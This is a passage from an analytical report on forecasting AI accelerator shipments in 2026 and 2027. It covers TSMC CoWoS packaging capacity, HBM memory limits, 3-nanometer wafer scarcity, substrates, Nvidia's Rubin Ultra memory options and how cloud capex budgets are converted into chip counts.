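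Packages per wafer is probably the less certain input. The film Nvidia showed in October 2025 had sixteen Blackwells on a wafer, not fourteen. With sixteen packages per wafer and a 98% yield, the B300 allocation would produce 6.1 million packages, 12% more than Chan and colleagues calculated. Their lower figure may already include some losses, or the B300's layout may differ from the one in the film.

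Future packages will be larger still. TSMC measures them in reticles, the largest area a chipmaking machine can print at once, roughly 860 square millimeters. It currently makes packages of 5.5 reticles and plans one of 14 by 2028, with around ten processor dies and 20 memory stacks, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Wafer ASP Reportedly Nears 7nm* (2026). By area alone, at most five of those would fit on a wafer, and fewer in practice, because rectangular packages leave gaps around the edge of a round wafer. TSMC is developing a method called CoPoS that uses panels instead of wafers, so forecasters will need another unit of capacity once it is in production.

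### The weeks between packaging and sale

Epoch AI assumes that chips enter packaging 8 weeks before their sale appears in a company's accounts, with a range of 6 to 10. It uses the same timing for memory, which joins the package at this stage. For processor wafers, it assumes 10 weeks between the finished wafer and the sale, with a range of 8 to 14. A separate Epoch AI analysis used about 16 weeks for processor dies, probably because it counted from an earlier point in their manufacture.

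Eight weeks is a little over 60% of a quarter. Epoch therefore assigns two-thirds of the packaging and memory in a quarter's chips to the previous quarter and one-third to the quarter of sale. For processor wafers, the split is about 77% and 23%.

This shift makes a large difference when production is growing fast. Chan and colleagues at Morgan Stanley allocated 225,000 wafers to the TPUs that Broadcom supplies in 2026, enough for 3.28 million chips. Epoch estimated sales of about 441,000 TPUs in the first quarter, and You's figures imply about 1.3 million over the next two quarters. If Broadcom then sold 1 million in the fourth quarter and 1.2 million in the first quarter of 2027, its sales in calendar 2026 would total 2.74 million. But about 3.25 million chips would have entered packaging that year: a third of those sold in the first quarter, all of those sold in the next three, and two-thirds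 of those sold in the first quarter of 2027. The wafer allocation could therefore be almost exactly right while a forecast of 3.28 million shipments was about half a million too high.

The lag also reduces the effect of capacity revisions. With an eight-week lag, chips sold in 2026 entered packaging between early November 2025 and early November 2026. If capacity climbs evenly from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers per month during 2026, that period provides about 1.09 million wafers, compared with 1.2 million in calendar 2026. Raising the year-end target from 100,000 to 130,000 adds only about 13% to the year's shipments.

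Some packages take much longer to sell, or never sell. Epoch estimates that 600,000 to 700,000 of Nvidia's H20s used packaging capacity before export restrictions stopped their sale. Nvidia also ended 2025 with an inventory of about 700,000 H200s, according to Reuters. At 27 packages per wafer, those H200s had used about 26,000 wafers of packaging capacity without yet producing any revenue.

The most recent quarter is the hardest to estimate because most of the chips packaged in it have not been sold. For the fourth quarter of 2025, Epoch therefore used Nvidia's inventory instead of sales. Nvidia had $8.8 billion of unfinished goods in January 2026. Epoch assumed that about 70% of the unfinished GPUs had already entered packaging, and considered 55% to 82% plausible.

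### How the capacity forecast for 2026 changed

Forecasts of TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026 first fell and then rose. Several figures attributed to TrendForce come from its news service, which is separate from its research team and relays reports from the Taiwanese press. TrendForce's *TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient* (2024) relays a report from MoneyDJ, *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) relays one from Commercial Times, and *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) relays one from Economic Daily News. Other estimates came from DIGITIMES, Morgan Stanley and equipment makers. Deep News' *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast* (2025) reported the Morgan Stanley estimate, and Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) reported the one from equipment makers.

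| Date | Origin of the estimate | TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026 (wafers per month) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | MoneyDJ | 140,000 to 150,000, up from 100,000 to 120,000 |
| December 2024 | Commercial Times | 90,000 |
| August 2025 | DIGITIMES | About 100,000 |
| November 2025 | Morgan Stanley | At least 120,000 to 130,000, up from 100,000 |
| May 2026 | Morgan Stanley | 120,000 |
| June 2026 | Investors cited by Economic Daily News | 120,000 to 140,000 |
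| July 2026 | Equipment makers | Over 130,000, up from 110,000 |

An analyst who started from the December 2024 figure would have seen a series of increases, but MoneyDJ had reported a higher figure two months earlier. Whether 130,000 counts as an upward revision therefore depends on which earlier forecast it is compared with.

Morgan Stanley reasoned in November 2025 that packaging would have to expand to match TSMC's new processor capacity, and raised its figure accordingly. After Jensen Huang visited Taiwan to secure supplies for Rubin, TSMC had decided to add 20,000 wafers per month of capacity for 3-nanometer chips, the type of processor that Rubin uses. The bank's later figures allow a rough check. Chan and colleagues estimated that Rubin would need 165,000 processor wafers and 260,000 packaging wafers in 2026. At that ratio, another 20,000 processor wafers would need about 31,500 packaging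 wafers. That is close to the upper end of the bank's increase of 20,000 to 30,000, although some of the new processor capacity could go to other chips.

Annual capacity forecasts don't always match monthly ones. In April 2026, investors expected TSMC to have capacity for about 1.3 million wafers that year and 2 million in 2027, according to TrendForce. A steady rise from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers per month gives only 1.2 million for 2026. To reach 1.3 million, capacity would have to rise to almost 147,000 wafers per month by year-end or grow faster early in the year. The 2027 forecast matches better, since a steady rise from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers per month gives 1.98 million.

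The 200,000-wafer target is now the most widely reported for 2027. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, attributed it to market talk. Equipment makers treated it as a low estimate, and optimists hoped for 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of 2027. In September, AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gave a more cautious schedule of 260,000 by 2028. Two months before the 200,000 figure appeared, Morgan Stanley had expected 165,000 at TSMC by the end of 2027, plus 80,000 at other companies.

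ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, and Amkor do some of the packaging that TSMC lacks the capacity to do. The June 2026 report added 50,000 to 60,000 wafers per month from these companies to TSMC's own capacity, bringing the industry total to nearly 200,000 per month in 2026. A headline about 200,000 wafers could therefore refer to the whole industry in 2026 or to TSMC alone in 2027.

### How much capacity Nvidia has

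Estimates of Nvidia's 2026 allocation rose even faster than those of total capacity. In July 2025, Morgan Stanley expected the company to use about 595,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026, with 510,000 from TSMC and around 80,000 from Amkor and ASE, according to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025). DIGITIMES later reported that Nvidia had booked 800,000 to 850,000 wafers, according to Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*. By May 2026, Chan and colleagues estimated 875,000, 47% more than Morgan Stanley had ten months earlier.

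The DIGITIMES and Morgan Stanley figures may not measure the same thing. Zuhair presents the DIGITIMES figure of 800,000 to 850,000 wafers as capacity at TSMC and says it is more than half of TSMC's total. If TSMC packages 1.2 million wafers in 2026, Nvidia's booking would be about 70% of its output. Morgan Stanley gives Nvidia 680,000 wafers at TSMC, or 57%. The DIGITIMES figure fits "more than half" better if it also includes outside packaging companies, but this isn't clear from the report.

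Morgan Stanley's breakdown by supplier, with 680,000 wafers at TSMC and 165,000 elsewhere, is 30,000 short of its total of 875,000. The breakdown by product does add up to the total. It includes 90,000 wafers for Nvidia's Vera CPU and 60,000 for a group of other products, which leaves 725,000 for the three main GPUs.

Between July 2025 and May 2026, the forecast number of chips grew by 77%, while the number of wafers grew by 42%. GMT8 Press tied the July forecast of 5.4 million chips, including 2.4 million Rubins, to the 510,000 wafers at TSMC. The May figures imply 9.57 million GPUs from 725,000 wafers.

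The packages-per-wafer figures in the May note also fit the July numbers. The 2.4 million Rubins need 300,000 wafers at eight per wafer. The remaining 210,000 wafers would hold 2.94 million B300s, close to the 3 million other chips in the forecast. Morgan Stanley had apparently kept roughly the same chip sizes but changed its product mix a lot. It now expected somewhat fewer Rubins, many more B300s, and 2 million H200s from only 75,000 wafers. The H200s account for almost half of the increase in chips but are much less powerful than the newer GPUs, so total computing power rose by a smaller proportion than the number of chips.

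Even estimates of past wafer use differ. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about 377,000 wafers in 2025, while Morgan Stanley's figure is 425,000, or 13% more. Epoch infers its figure from estimated sales and inventory, while Morgan Stanley relies on conversations with suppliers, so a gap of this size is not surprising. The estimates for 2024 are closer, at 187,000 from Epoch, 192,000 from JP Morgan and 200,000 from Morgan Stanley.

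Estimates for custom chips are also hard to compare because some are labeled by supplier and others by chip. JP Morgan put Broadcom's use of CoWoS at 96,000 wafers in 2025, while Epoch put the TPU's at 81,000. The Broadcom figure may include chips for Meta and other customers. From 2026, it will exclude the TPUs that Google develops with MediaTek, for which Chan and colleagues allocated another 40,000 wafers.

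### What TSMC leaves out

TSMC could settle many of these disagreements by publishing its planned CoWoS capacity. In October 2025, an analyst asked for its 2026 CoWoS plans, and management declined to give figures, according to VectorShift's summary of the call. In May 2026, however, TSMC said at its technology symposium that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, TrendForce reported.

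A growth rate is useful only with a starting level. Morgan Stanley estimates that TSMC could package 10,000 wafers per month at the end of 2022. Five years of 80% annual growth would raise that to 189,000, roughly the reported target for 2027. Starting from 12,000 would give 227,000. The press also misreported the rate. In April, TrendForce, citing Commercial Times, reported that advanced packaging would grow by about 80% over the whole period rather than per year. If that applied to CoWoS, capacity would reach only 18,000 wafers per month in 2027, a level TSMC passed in 2024.

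Most capacity estimates therefore come from companies that sell TSMC its equipment. TSMC has to tell them what it will need, often more than a year in advance. By October 2024, it had given suppliers its 2026 requirements and placed orders, according to MoneyDJ. In early 2026, it shared an estimate for all of 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026). A supplier that knows how many machines TSMC wants can estimate how many wafers those machines will process, and analysts and reporters ask the supplier for that estimate.

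Equipment orders are a better basis for forecasts than guesswork because they cost money and come before production. They are still indirect evidence of output, since TSMC can delay a delivery, a building may not be ready, and a machine needs testing before it adds to output. Equipment makers also benefit when investors expect more orders. When several publications give the same figure, their agreement adds little confidence because they may all have relied on the same few suppliers.

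Equipment lead times limit how late a forecast can sensibly change. In July 2026, suppliers needed at least seven to nine months to deliver equipment, so machines for use by the end of 2026 had to be ordered by about May. If packaging and sale take another eight weeks, equipment ordered after March could hardly affect that year's shipments. A rise in the year-end forecast after that date is more likely to reflect better information about existing orders than a new decision by TSMC. The same lead times put the 2027 target at some risk, because in July TSMC had still not decided how to divide the equipment orders among its suppliers.

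### When customers order too much

Suppliers also hear about customers' bookings, which can exaggerate demand during a shortage. A customer that expects to receive 80% of its order has a reason to ask for 125% of what it needs. Once capacity catches up, the customer can cancel the excess. Packaging suppliers then see orders fall, although the customer still wants the same number of chips.

Reports of such cuts unsettled investors in early 2025. In January, Commercial Times reported that AMD and Broadcom were giving up CoWoS-S capacity because demand was slowing, and Economic Daily News reported that Nvidia might cut its CoWoS-S orders by as much as 80%. Both stories appeared in TrendForce's *TSMC Faces Order Cut Fears* (2025). TrendForce's *NVIDIA's CoWoS Orders Reportedly Face Decline Concerns as Hopper Ends* (2025) described further reports of falling orders in March, as Hopper neared the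 end of its life.

Part of the explanation was that Nvidia was changing products. Blackwell needs CoWoS-L, so Nvidia was moving 60% of its demand away from CoWoS-S, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Is Expected to Increase Shipments of Blackwell GPUs Featuring CoWoS-L* (2025). Zuhair's *NVIDIA's CEO Jensen Huang Addresses CoWoS Order Cut Rumors* reports that Huang said the same. A supplier that worked only on CoWoS-S would have seen its orders collapse while Nvidia's total demand grew.

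In *CoWoS Production Capacity Will Continuously Adjust to Meet Actual Demand* (2025), TrendForce named overbooking as the other cause of TSMC's capacity adjustment, saying that customers had previously ordered too much. Cloud providers' orders for AI servers had hardly changed, and TrendForce still expected total demand for CoWoS to double in 2025. It also named risks, including problems with the supply of Blackwell racks and the possible effect of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose efficient models had raised doubts about how many chips the industry needed.

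Later estimates support TrendForce's reading. Morgan Stanley estimates that total CoWoS demand rose from 370,000 wafers in 2024 to 690,000 in 2025, and that Nvidia's more than doubled. AMD and Broadcom, which had supposedly given up capacity, also used more than the year before. Cutting the 2025 shipment forecast in proportion to the reported order cuts would have been a serious mistake. But forecasters could not have known this from the reports alone, because a real fall in demand would have looked much the same to a supplier.

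The shortage of 2026 raises the same problem. Investors cited in June put the gap between CoWoS supply and demand at about 20% and expected it to fall to 10% by the end of the year. If customers have ordered 10% more than they need, excess orders account for all of the remaining gap. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that CoWoS was still in short supply in September. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relayed a report, which TSMC had not confirmed, that the company might raise packaging prices. A higher price would do little to discourage excess orders. Epoch assumes that a CoWoS-L wafer costs $17,000, so a 20% increase would add about $240 to the cost of a B300, which sells for around $40,000.

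Wei told analysts in July that he believed every customer's demand figures, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore judges for itself how much to build. It checks the buildings, locations and racks of customers' data centers to make sure its chips won't sit in inventory. Outside forecasters can see some of that construction, but not the individual orders that TSMC compares it with.

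## Memory, wafers and other parts that limit output

TSMC can package a chip only when it has working processor dies and memory stacks to put on the interposer. The number of finished chips is therefore the smallest of the numbers that the separate inputs allow:

output = smallest value of (supply of an input ÷ amount needed per chip)

Take a chip like Nvidia's B300, and suppose the industry has these supplies for one quarter:

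| Input | Supply | Needed per chip | Chips possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | 100,000 CoWoS wafers | 1/14 of a wafer | 1.4 million |
| Memory | 9.6 million stacks | 8 stacks | 1.2 million |
| Processors | 3.2 million working dies | 2 dies | 1.6 million |

Memory limits the industry to 1.2 million finished chips. If TSMC adds 50% to its packaging capacity, it can package 2.1 million chips, but output stays at 1.2 million because there is no memory for the rest. Adding 10% more memory instead yields another 120,000 chips. More memory continues to raise output until the supply reaches 11.2 million stacks, when the original packaging capacity becomes the limit.

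### How much silicon and memory each chip uses

To find the binding constraint, a forecaster has to know how much of each input a chip uses. Epoch AI uses this formula for processor wafers, also called logic wafers:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

"Chips per wafer" is the number of dies that fit on a wafer divided by the number of dies in each chip. Suppose a wafer fits 60 large dies, enough for 30 chips with two dies each. If 70% of the dies and 95% of the packages work, the wafer produces about 20 finished chips, and making a million chips takes about 50,000 wafers. If only 50% of the dies work, the low end of what Epoch considers typical for advanced chips, it takes about 70,000 wafers.

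The formula for memory gives an amount in dollars:

HBM = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Packaging yield appears in both formulas to account for the dies and memory lost in failed packages. At $15 per gigabyte and a 95% yield, a million B300s with 288 GB each need about $4.5 billion of HBM. Epoch AI estimates that the world bought $11.2 billion of HBM in the fourth quarter of 2025, which would have been enough for 2.5 million B300s if all of it had gone to them.

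Epoch works in dollars because the best public figures for total HBM supply are in dollars. To estimate that total, it divides a memory maker's HBM revenue by that company's market share. Both numbers are often estimates, so the quarterly totals are rough. For logic wafers, it divides TSMC's revenue from each type of wafer by an assumed price. At $20,000 per wafer, TSMC's 3-nanometer revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025 is equivalent to 400,000 wafers, 4% more than SemiAnalysis estimated.

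Memory revenue is a less reliable measure of supply when prices are rising, because it can grow even if suppliers ship no more chips. A forecast for 2027 needs to measure memory in gigabytes.

### How the constraint moved from packaging to memory

Epoch AI used these formulas to estimate how much of the world's supply went to the four main US designers of AI accelerators: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

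| Quarter | Share of CoWoS supply | Share of HBM supply |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 84% | 97% |

In late 2024, the four companies were using almost all of the world's CoWoS capacity but only about two-thirds of its HBM. By the end of 2025, they had some spare CoWoS capacity but almost no spare HBM. SK Hynix and Micron had also sold out their HBM for the year, which supports the estimate.

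The biggest cause of the strain on memory supply was the increase in memory per chip. An H100 has 80 GB, an H200 has 141 GB, a B200 has 192 GB and a B300 has 288 GB. Nvidia kept adding memory so that its chips could hold larger models, according to SemiAnalysis. A B300 has 3.6 times as much memory as an H100 but uses a little less than twice as much of a CoWoS wafer as a Hopper chip. Replacing Hoppers with B300s therefore strained memory supply more than CoWoS packaging, which TSMC was also expanding quickly. Nvidia's spending on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) nearly tripled in 2025, from about $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the world HBM market roughly doubled.

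Export controls also explain part of the change. The United States restricted HBM exports to China from December 2024, and Chinese companies stockpiled before the rules took effect. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone sent them about 7 million stacks that month. In Epoch's figures, HBM not used by the four US designers fell from about $2.65 billion that quarter to $940 million the next. The four companies' purchases rose by only about 15%, but their share rose from 64% to 85% because the rest of the market shrank so much. The later rise in their share to 97% is better evidence of a shortage, since total supply grew by more than 70% over the three quarters of that rise.

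The 14% to 17% of CoWoS capacity that Epoch could not assign after the first quarter of 2025 was not necessarily idle, because other chip designers may have used some of it. The 97% share of HBM depends heavily on how much of Nvidia's inventory Epoch assigns to the fourth quarter. For 2025 as a whole, Epoch puts the four companies' share at about 90%.

The four AI chip designers used only about 10% of advanced logic wafers in 2025, and Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometer wafers than all four combined. Another Epoch AI analysis put the share at about 12%, but it compared the chips with wafer production from an earlier period, when production was lower. Either way, AI chip designers could still get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, so logic was unlikely to be the main limit that year.

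### Why memory makers can't quickly make more HBM

Memory makers produce HBM from wafers of DRAM, the same kind of memory that phones and computers use. They cut the wafers into dies, stack 8 or 12 dies, connect them vertically and test the stack. Nvidia's Rubin uses the newest generation, HBM4, which takes over six months from DRAM wafer to final packaging, according to TrendForce News' *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Tapped as NVIDIA Rubin HBM4 Suppliers* (2026). Another eight weeks pass between CoWoS packaging and sale, so the memory in a Rubin sold in December was already in production by about April.

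A gigabyte of HBM uses roughly three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, SemiAnalysis, March 2026) estimates that the ratio could approach four with HBM4. It also calculates that a 25% fall in shipments of phones, computers and other consumer devices would free memory equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. But because HBM needs three to four times the wafer capacity, converting the freed capacity would meet only 20% to 27% of that demand.

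The same calculation puts HBM demand in 2026 at roughly 4.4 billion GB, enough for 15 million chips at 288 GB each. Nvidia said on December 1 that it was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, and 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, calculated that this requires 576,000 HBM4 stacks a month. At 36 GB per stack, that is about 21 million GB, or 6% of average monthly HBM demand, so most of the demand still comes from other accelerators.

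Memory makers also now have less reason to switch capacity to HBM. Ordinary DRAM has become so expensive that its profit margins are close to or above those on HBM contracts, according to Chiam and colleagues. Customers who want more HBM may have to pay enough to make up the difference, TrendForce reported. Nvidia's commitments for supply and capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, largely because of memory purchases, according to TrendForce News' *NVIDIA’s Supply Commitments Soar to $279B as Memory Costs Surge* (2026). The increase shows how much Nvidia values secure supply, but higher prices may account for part of it, so it can't be converted directly into a number of chips.

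Building new memory factories takes years. SK Hynix opened the cleanroom of its M15X plant in South Korea in October 2025 and began commercial production in February 2026, according to Silicon Wire's *The HBM4 Race*. If the plant's first wafers went into HBM4, they could not have reached a sold accelerator before about October 2026, a year after the cleanroom opened and much longer after construction began. Silicon Wire reports that mass production at SK Hynix's packaging plant in Indiana is due in the second half of 2028.

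*HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (권, 2026) reports that SK Hynix plans to double its memory capacity over five years. That is about 15% a year. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) forecasts that HBM shipments, measured in bits, will grow by 50% to 60% in 2027 and still fall short of demand. If other memory makers expand about as fast as SK Hynix, much of the growth in HBM has to come from capacity that now makes ordinary DRAM, or from denser dies and better yields.

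The supply of usable memory also depends on the speed Nvidia requires. Nvidia wanted HBM4 to run at about 11 gigabits per second on each connection, which memory makers found hard to achieve at good yields. TrendForce's *HBM4 Mass Production Delayed to End of 1Q26* (2026) reported that this requirement contributed to a delay in mass production. Nvidia has since lowered Rubin's published memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second while keeping its capacity at 288 GB, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026). With eight stacks and 2,048 data connections per stack, that lowers the speed of each connection from 10.7 to 9.4 gigabits per second. The lower requirement could let Nvidia use stacks that would have failed at the higher speed, and so make more Rubins, though Nvidia hasn't given this as the reason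 for the change.

### The shortage of 3-nanometer wafers

Logic wafers became scarcer in 2026 because nearly every major accelerator moved to TSMC's 3-nanometer process at about the same time. Nvidia's Blackwell uses an older process, but its Rubin chips, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3 all use 3-nanometer wafers. Nvidia's Vera CPU and the chips that connect Rubin racks draw on the same wafer supply.

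Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures are not directly comparable with Epoch's 10% for 2025, because they include CPUs and networking chips and exclude the 5-nanometer wafers that many other products use. If AI does take 86% in 2027, there would be little 3-nanometer output left for AI companies to take from phone makers.

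SemiAnalysis forecasts that phones will use 437,000 of these wafers in 2026. If TSMC moved 5% of them to accelerators, it could make about 100,000 more Rubins or 300,000 more TPU v7s. If it moved 25%, it could make about 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPU v7s. The analysts note that those chips would also need memory and packaging.

The larger case implies about 6.4 Rubins per wafer. Morgan Stanley's figures of 165,000 processor wafers for 2.08 million Rubins imply about twice as many. SemiAnalysis may be counting wafers for the CPUs and networking chips that go with each GPU, or assuming lower yields. Forecasts based on 3-nanometer capacity could therefore differ by a factor of two even if they used the same number of wafers.

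TSMC can't add much more capacity soon because it lacks cleanroom space, the dust-free factory floor it has to build before it can install chipmaking machines. Chiam and colleagues expected the shortage to last about two years from March 2026. In the meantime, they expected TSMC to run its lines above their rated capacity and move some production steps to other factories.

They also thought packaging was becoming less of a problem, partly because TSMC plans its CoWoS capacity around the number of wafers it will have. In July, however, TSMC's chief executive described packaging as a limit on his customers' growth. The two views may be about different chips. Blackwell doesn't need 3-nanometer wafers, so packaging or memory could limit it while wafers limit Rubin and the TPU. Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin in 2026. A forecast that assumes the same limit for the whole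 industry may therefore be wrong about both groups of chips.

### Glass cloth, substrates and circuit boards

By October 2026, shortages were spreading to less familiar parts. DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) named glass cloth, substrates and circuit boards alongside HBM as the parts that could limit shipments of the most advanced products in 2027.

The substrate is the small, many-layered board beneath the interposer. It carries power to the chip and links the chip's fine connections to the coarser ones on the main circuit board. Makers build it from layers of copper and an insulating film called ABF, around a core that contains glass cloth. A scarce kind of glass cloth called T-Glass expands very little when heated. Ordinary glass cloth would let a large package bend, which can break its connections. The main circuit board links the package to power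 supplies, CPUs and networking chips, and it needs more layers as systems carry faster signals and more power.

A forecaster can treat these parts like memory, dividing supply by the amount each chip needs. That amount is rising because the next generation of packages is larger and has more layers. If a package grows by 50% in area and its substrate goes from 9 layers to 12, each chip uses twice as much substrate material. A substrate maker would have to double its capacity to supply the same number of chips, and add more to make up for the extra defects in larger, more complicated boards.

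Substrate plants and glass furnaces usually take more than a year to build and equip, and chip companies have to test the product before they can rely on it. DIGITIMES's concern about 2027 fits that timetable, since factories that companies decided to build in late 2026 would add little supply before 2028.

### Cutting the memory in Rubin Ultra

Chip designers can't speed up the construction of a memory factory, but they can put less memory in each chip. Nvidia has been testing this with Rubin Ultra, Rubin's successor, which is due in 2027.

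When Jensen Huang announced Rubin Ultra in 2025, he said it would have 1 TB of HBM4E, an improved form of HBM4, in 16 stacks, according to 财联社's *英伟达据称测试降配版Rubin Ultra GPU，HBM短缺下芯片厂商如何破局？* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray* describes a version Nvidia showed later, with four processor dies and the same 1 TB. In August 2026, The Information reported that Nvidia was testing versions with 192 GB or 256 GB, including some with HBM4 and some with fewer stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*.

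TrendForce listed three alternatives to the original 12-layer HBM4E. Assuming 3 GB per layer for HBM4 and 4 GB for HBM4E, they would provide these amounts:

| Memory type | GB per stack | With 8 stacks | With 16 stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-layer HBM4 | 24 | 192 GB | 384 GB |
| 8-layer HBM4E | 32 | 256 GB | 512 GB |
| 12-layer HBM4 | 36 | 288 GB | 576 GB |
| 12-layer HBM4E | 48 | 384 GB | 768 GB |

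The two reported amounts match packages with eight stacks of 8-layer memory. If the samples also had two processor dies instead of four, Nvidia would be shrinking the chip as well as its memory. Memory per die would then fall from 256 GB to 96 GB or 128 GB, which is a large cut but much smaller than the drop from 1 TB to 192 GB suggests.

Nvidia has a reason to remove layers rather than whole stacks. Each stack has its own connections to the processor, so a shorter stack holds less data but can deliver it just as fast. TrendForce says Nvidia's main aim for Rubin Ultra is faster memory, with shipping more chips second. Shorter stacks are also easier to make. If each layer had a 1% chance of ruining the stack, about 92% of 8-layer stacks would work, compared with 89% of 12-layer stacks.

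Suppose memory makers can supply Nvidia with 288 million GB. That is enough for 1 million chips at 288 GB each, the amount in the current Rubin. It is enough for 1.5 million chips, or 50% more, at 192 GB each, but only about 280,000 at the original 1 TB.

A forecast of Nvidia's shipments could therefore rise by half without any increase in memory supply, though each chip would be less capable of running large models. A model that needs 5,760 GB fits on 20 chips with 288 GB each but takes 30 chips with 192 GB. Nvidia's customers could load 50,000 copies of it on either 1 million of the larger-memory chips or 1.5 million of the others. The 1.5 million chips would have more total processing power, which helps with work that isn't limited by memory, but customers would have to pay for more chips, power and networking to run the same number of copies. 财联社 cites SemiAnalysis as expecting some of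 the money saved on HBM to go to switches and optical links.

The 50% increase is also an upper limit, because the extra chips need wafers, packaging and substrates. If supplies of any of these were enough for only 1.2 million chips, the memory cut would raise output by 20%.

Nvidia has already made a similar choice with ordinary memory. In June, it decided to halve the memory attached to the Vera CPU in each Vera Rubin module so it could ship more modules, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (2026). Several cloud providers are also considering using less HBM in their own next-generation chips.

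Reports since August disagree about Rubin Ultra's memory. SamMobile (2026) reported late that month that Nvidia wanted a custom 8-layer HBM4E. Wang (2026) also described a move toward 8-layer stacks in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*. In October, DIGITIMES wrote that Nvidia was considering several tiers of memory. The same month, the Russian gaming site PlayGround.ru reported in *Samsung и SK hynix могут увеличить поставки 8-слойной HBM4* that 8-layer HBM4 would replace only some of the 12-layer stacks. Several versions with different amounts of memory would fit most of these reports. The 192 GB figure is best treated as a tested option, not as the specification.

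Until Nvidia settles how much memory its chips will have, a forecast for 2027 has to include a guess about memory per chip. DIGITIMES expects shipments of high-end cloud accelerators to grow by 64.5% that year, more than the 50% to 60% growth in HBM that TrendForce expects. If both are right and accelerators take the same share of HBM as before, average memory per chip has to fall by 3% to 9%. That could happen without cutting the memory in any individual product, because DIGITIMES expects the fastest growth in custom chips, some of which have less memory than Nvidia's. If average memory per chip rose by 20% instead, 55% more HBM, the midpoint of TrendForce's range, would be enough for only 29% more chips, less than half the growth DIGITIMES forecasts.

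## How cloud spending plans enter the forecast

Factory capacity shows how many accelerators the industry can make. To estimate how many customers will buy, analysts start from the budgets of the largest cloud providers. These companies publish guidance for their capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. A forecaster converts a budget into chips like this:

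chips = capex × share spent on servers × accelerators' share of server spending ÷ average price

The answer is the number of chips the company plans to pay for, which may be more than suppliers can deliver.

### From Alphabet's budget to a chip count

In July 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, raised its capex guidance for the year from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. About 60% was for servers and the rest for data centers and networking equipment, according to the financial data company S&P Global (2026). Alphabet doesn't say how much of the server money pays for accelerators. The table uses an assumed share of 55%, which is a third of the whole budget, split evenly between Google's own TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs.

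| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capex in 2026 | Midpoint of guidance | $200 billion |
| Servers | 60% of capex | $120 billion |
| Accelerators | 55% of server spending | $66 billion |
| TPUs | Half the money, $12,000 each | 2.75 million |
| Nvidia GPUs | Half the money, $40,000 per package | 0.83 million |

That makes about 3.6 million chips. Using either end of Alphabet's guidance changes the total by only 2.5%, so most of the uncertainty comes from the assumptions that Alphabet doesn't publish. If accelerators take 45% of server spending, the total falls to 2.9 million, and at 65% it rises to 4.2 million. The choice of chip matters even more, because the $66 billion would buy 5.5 million chips if it all went to TPUs but only 1.65 million if it all went to Nvidia GPUs.

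Supply estimates can rule out some of these answers. The bank Nomura estimates 2026 TPU shipments at about 3.8 million (杨, 2026, *受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%*), so Google can't be spending the whole amount on TPUs.

The price also has to cover the same hardware as the spending. If Google pays $49,000 per GPU package for complete racks, dividing that spending by a chip price of $40,000 overestimates the number of chips by more than 20%.

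Google now sells some TPUs to other companies as complete systems, and those chips may never appear in its capex. Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Alphabet didn't explain the increase, but TPUs waiting for buyers probably account for part of it. If they accounted for half of the increase, at $12,000 each, the capex calculation would miss about 450,000 chips.

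### What leases do to the budget

Guidance from different companies isn't directly comparable, because they count leases differently.

| Company | Guidance for 2026 in spring | In July | In October | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $180–190 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion | Purchases of property and equipment |
| Microsoft | About $190 billion | About $175 billion | About $170 billion | Purchases, plus the full value of finance leases when they start |
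| Meta | $125–145 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion | Purchases, plus principal payments on finance leases |

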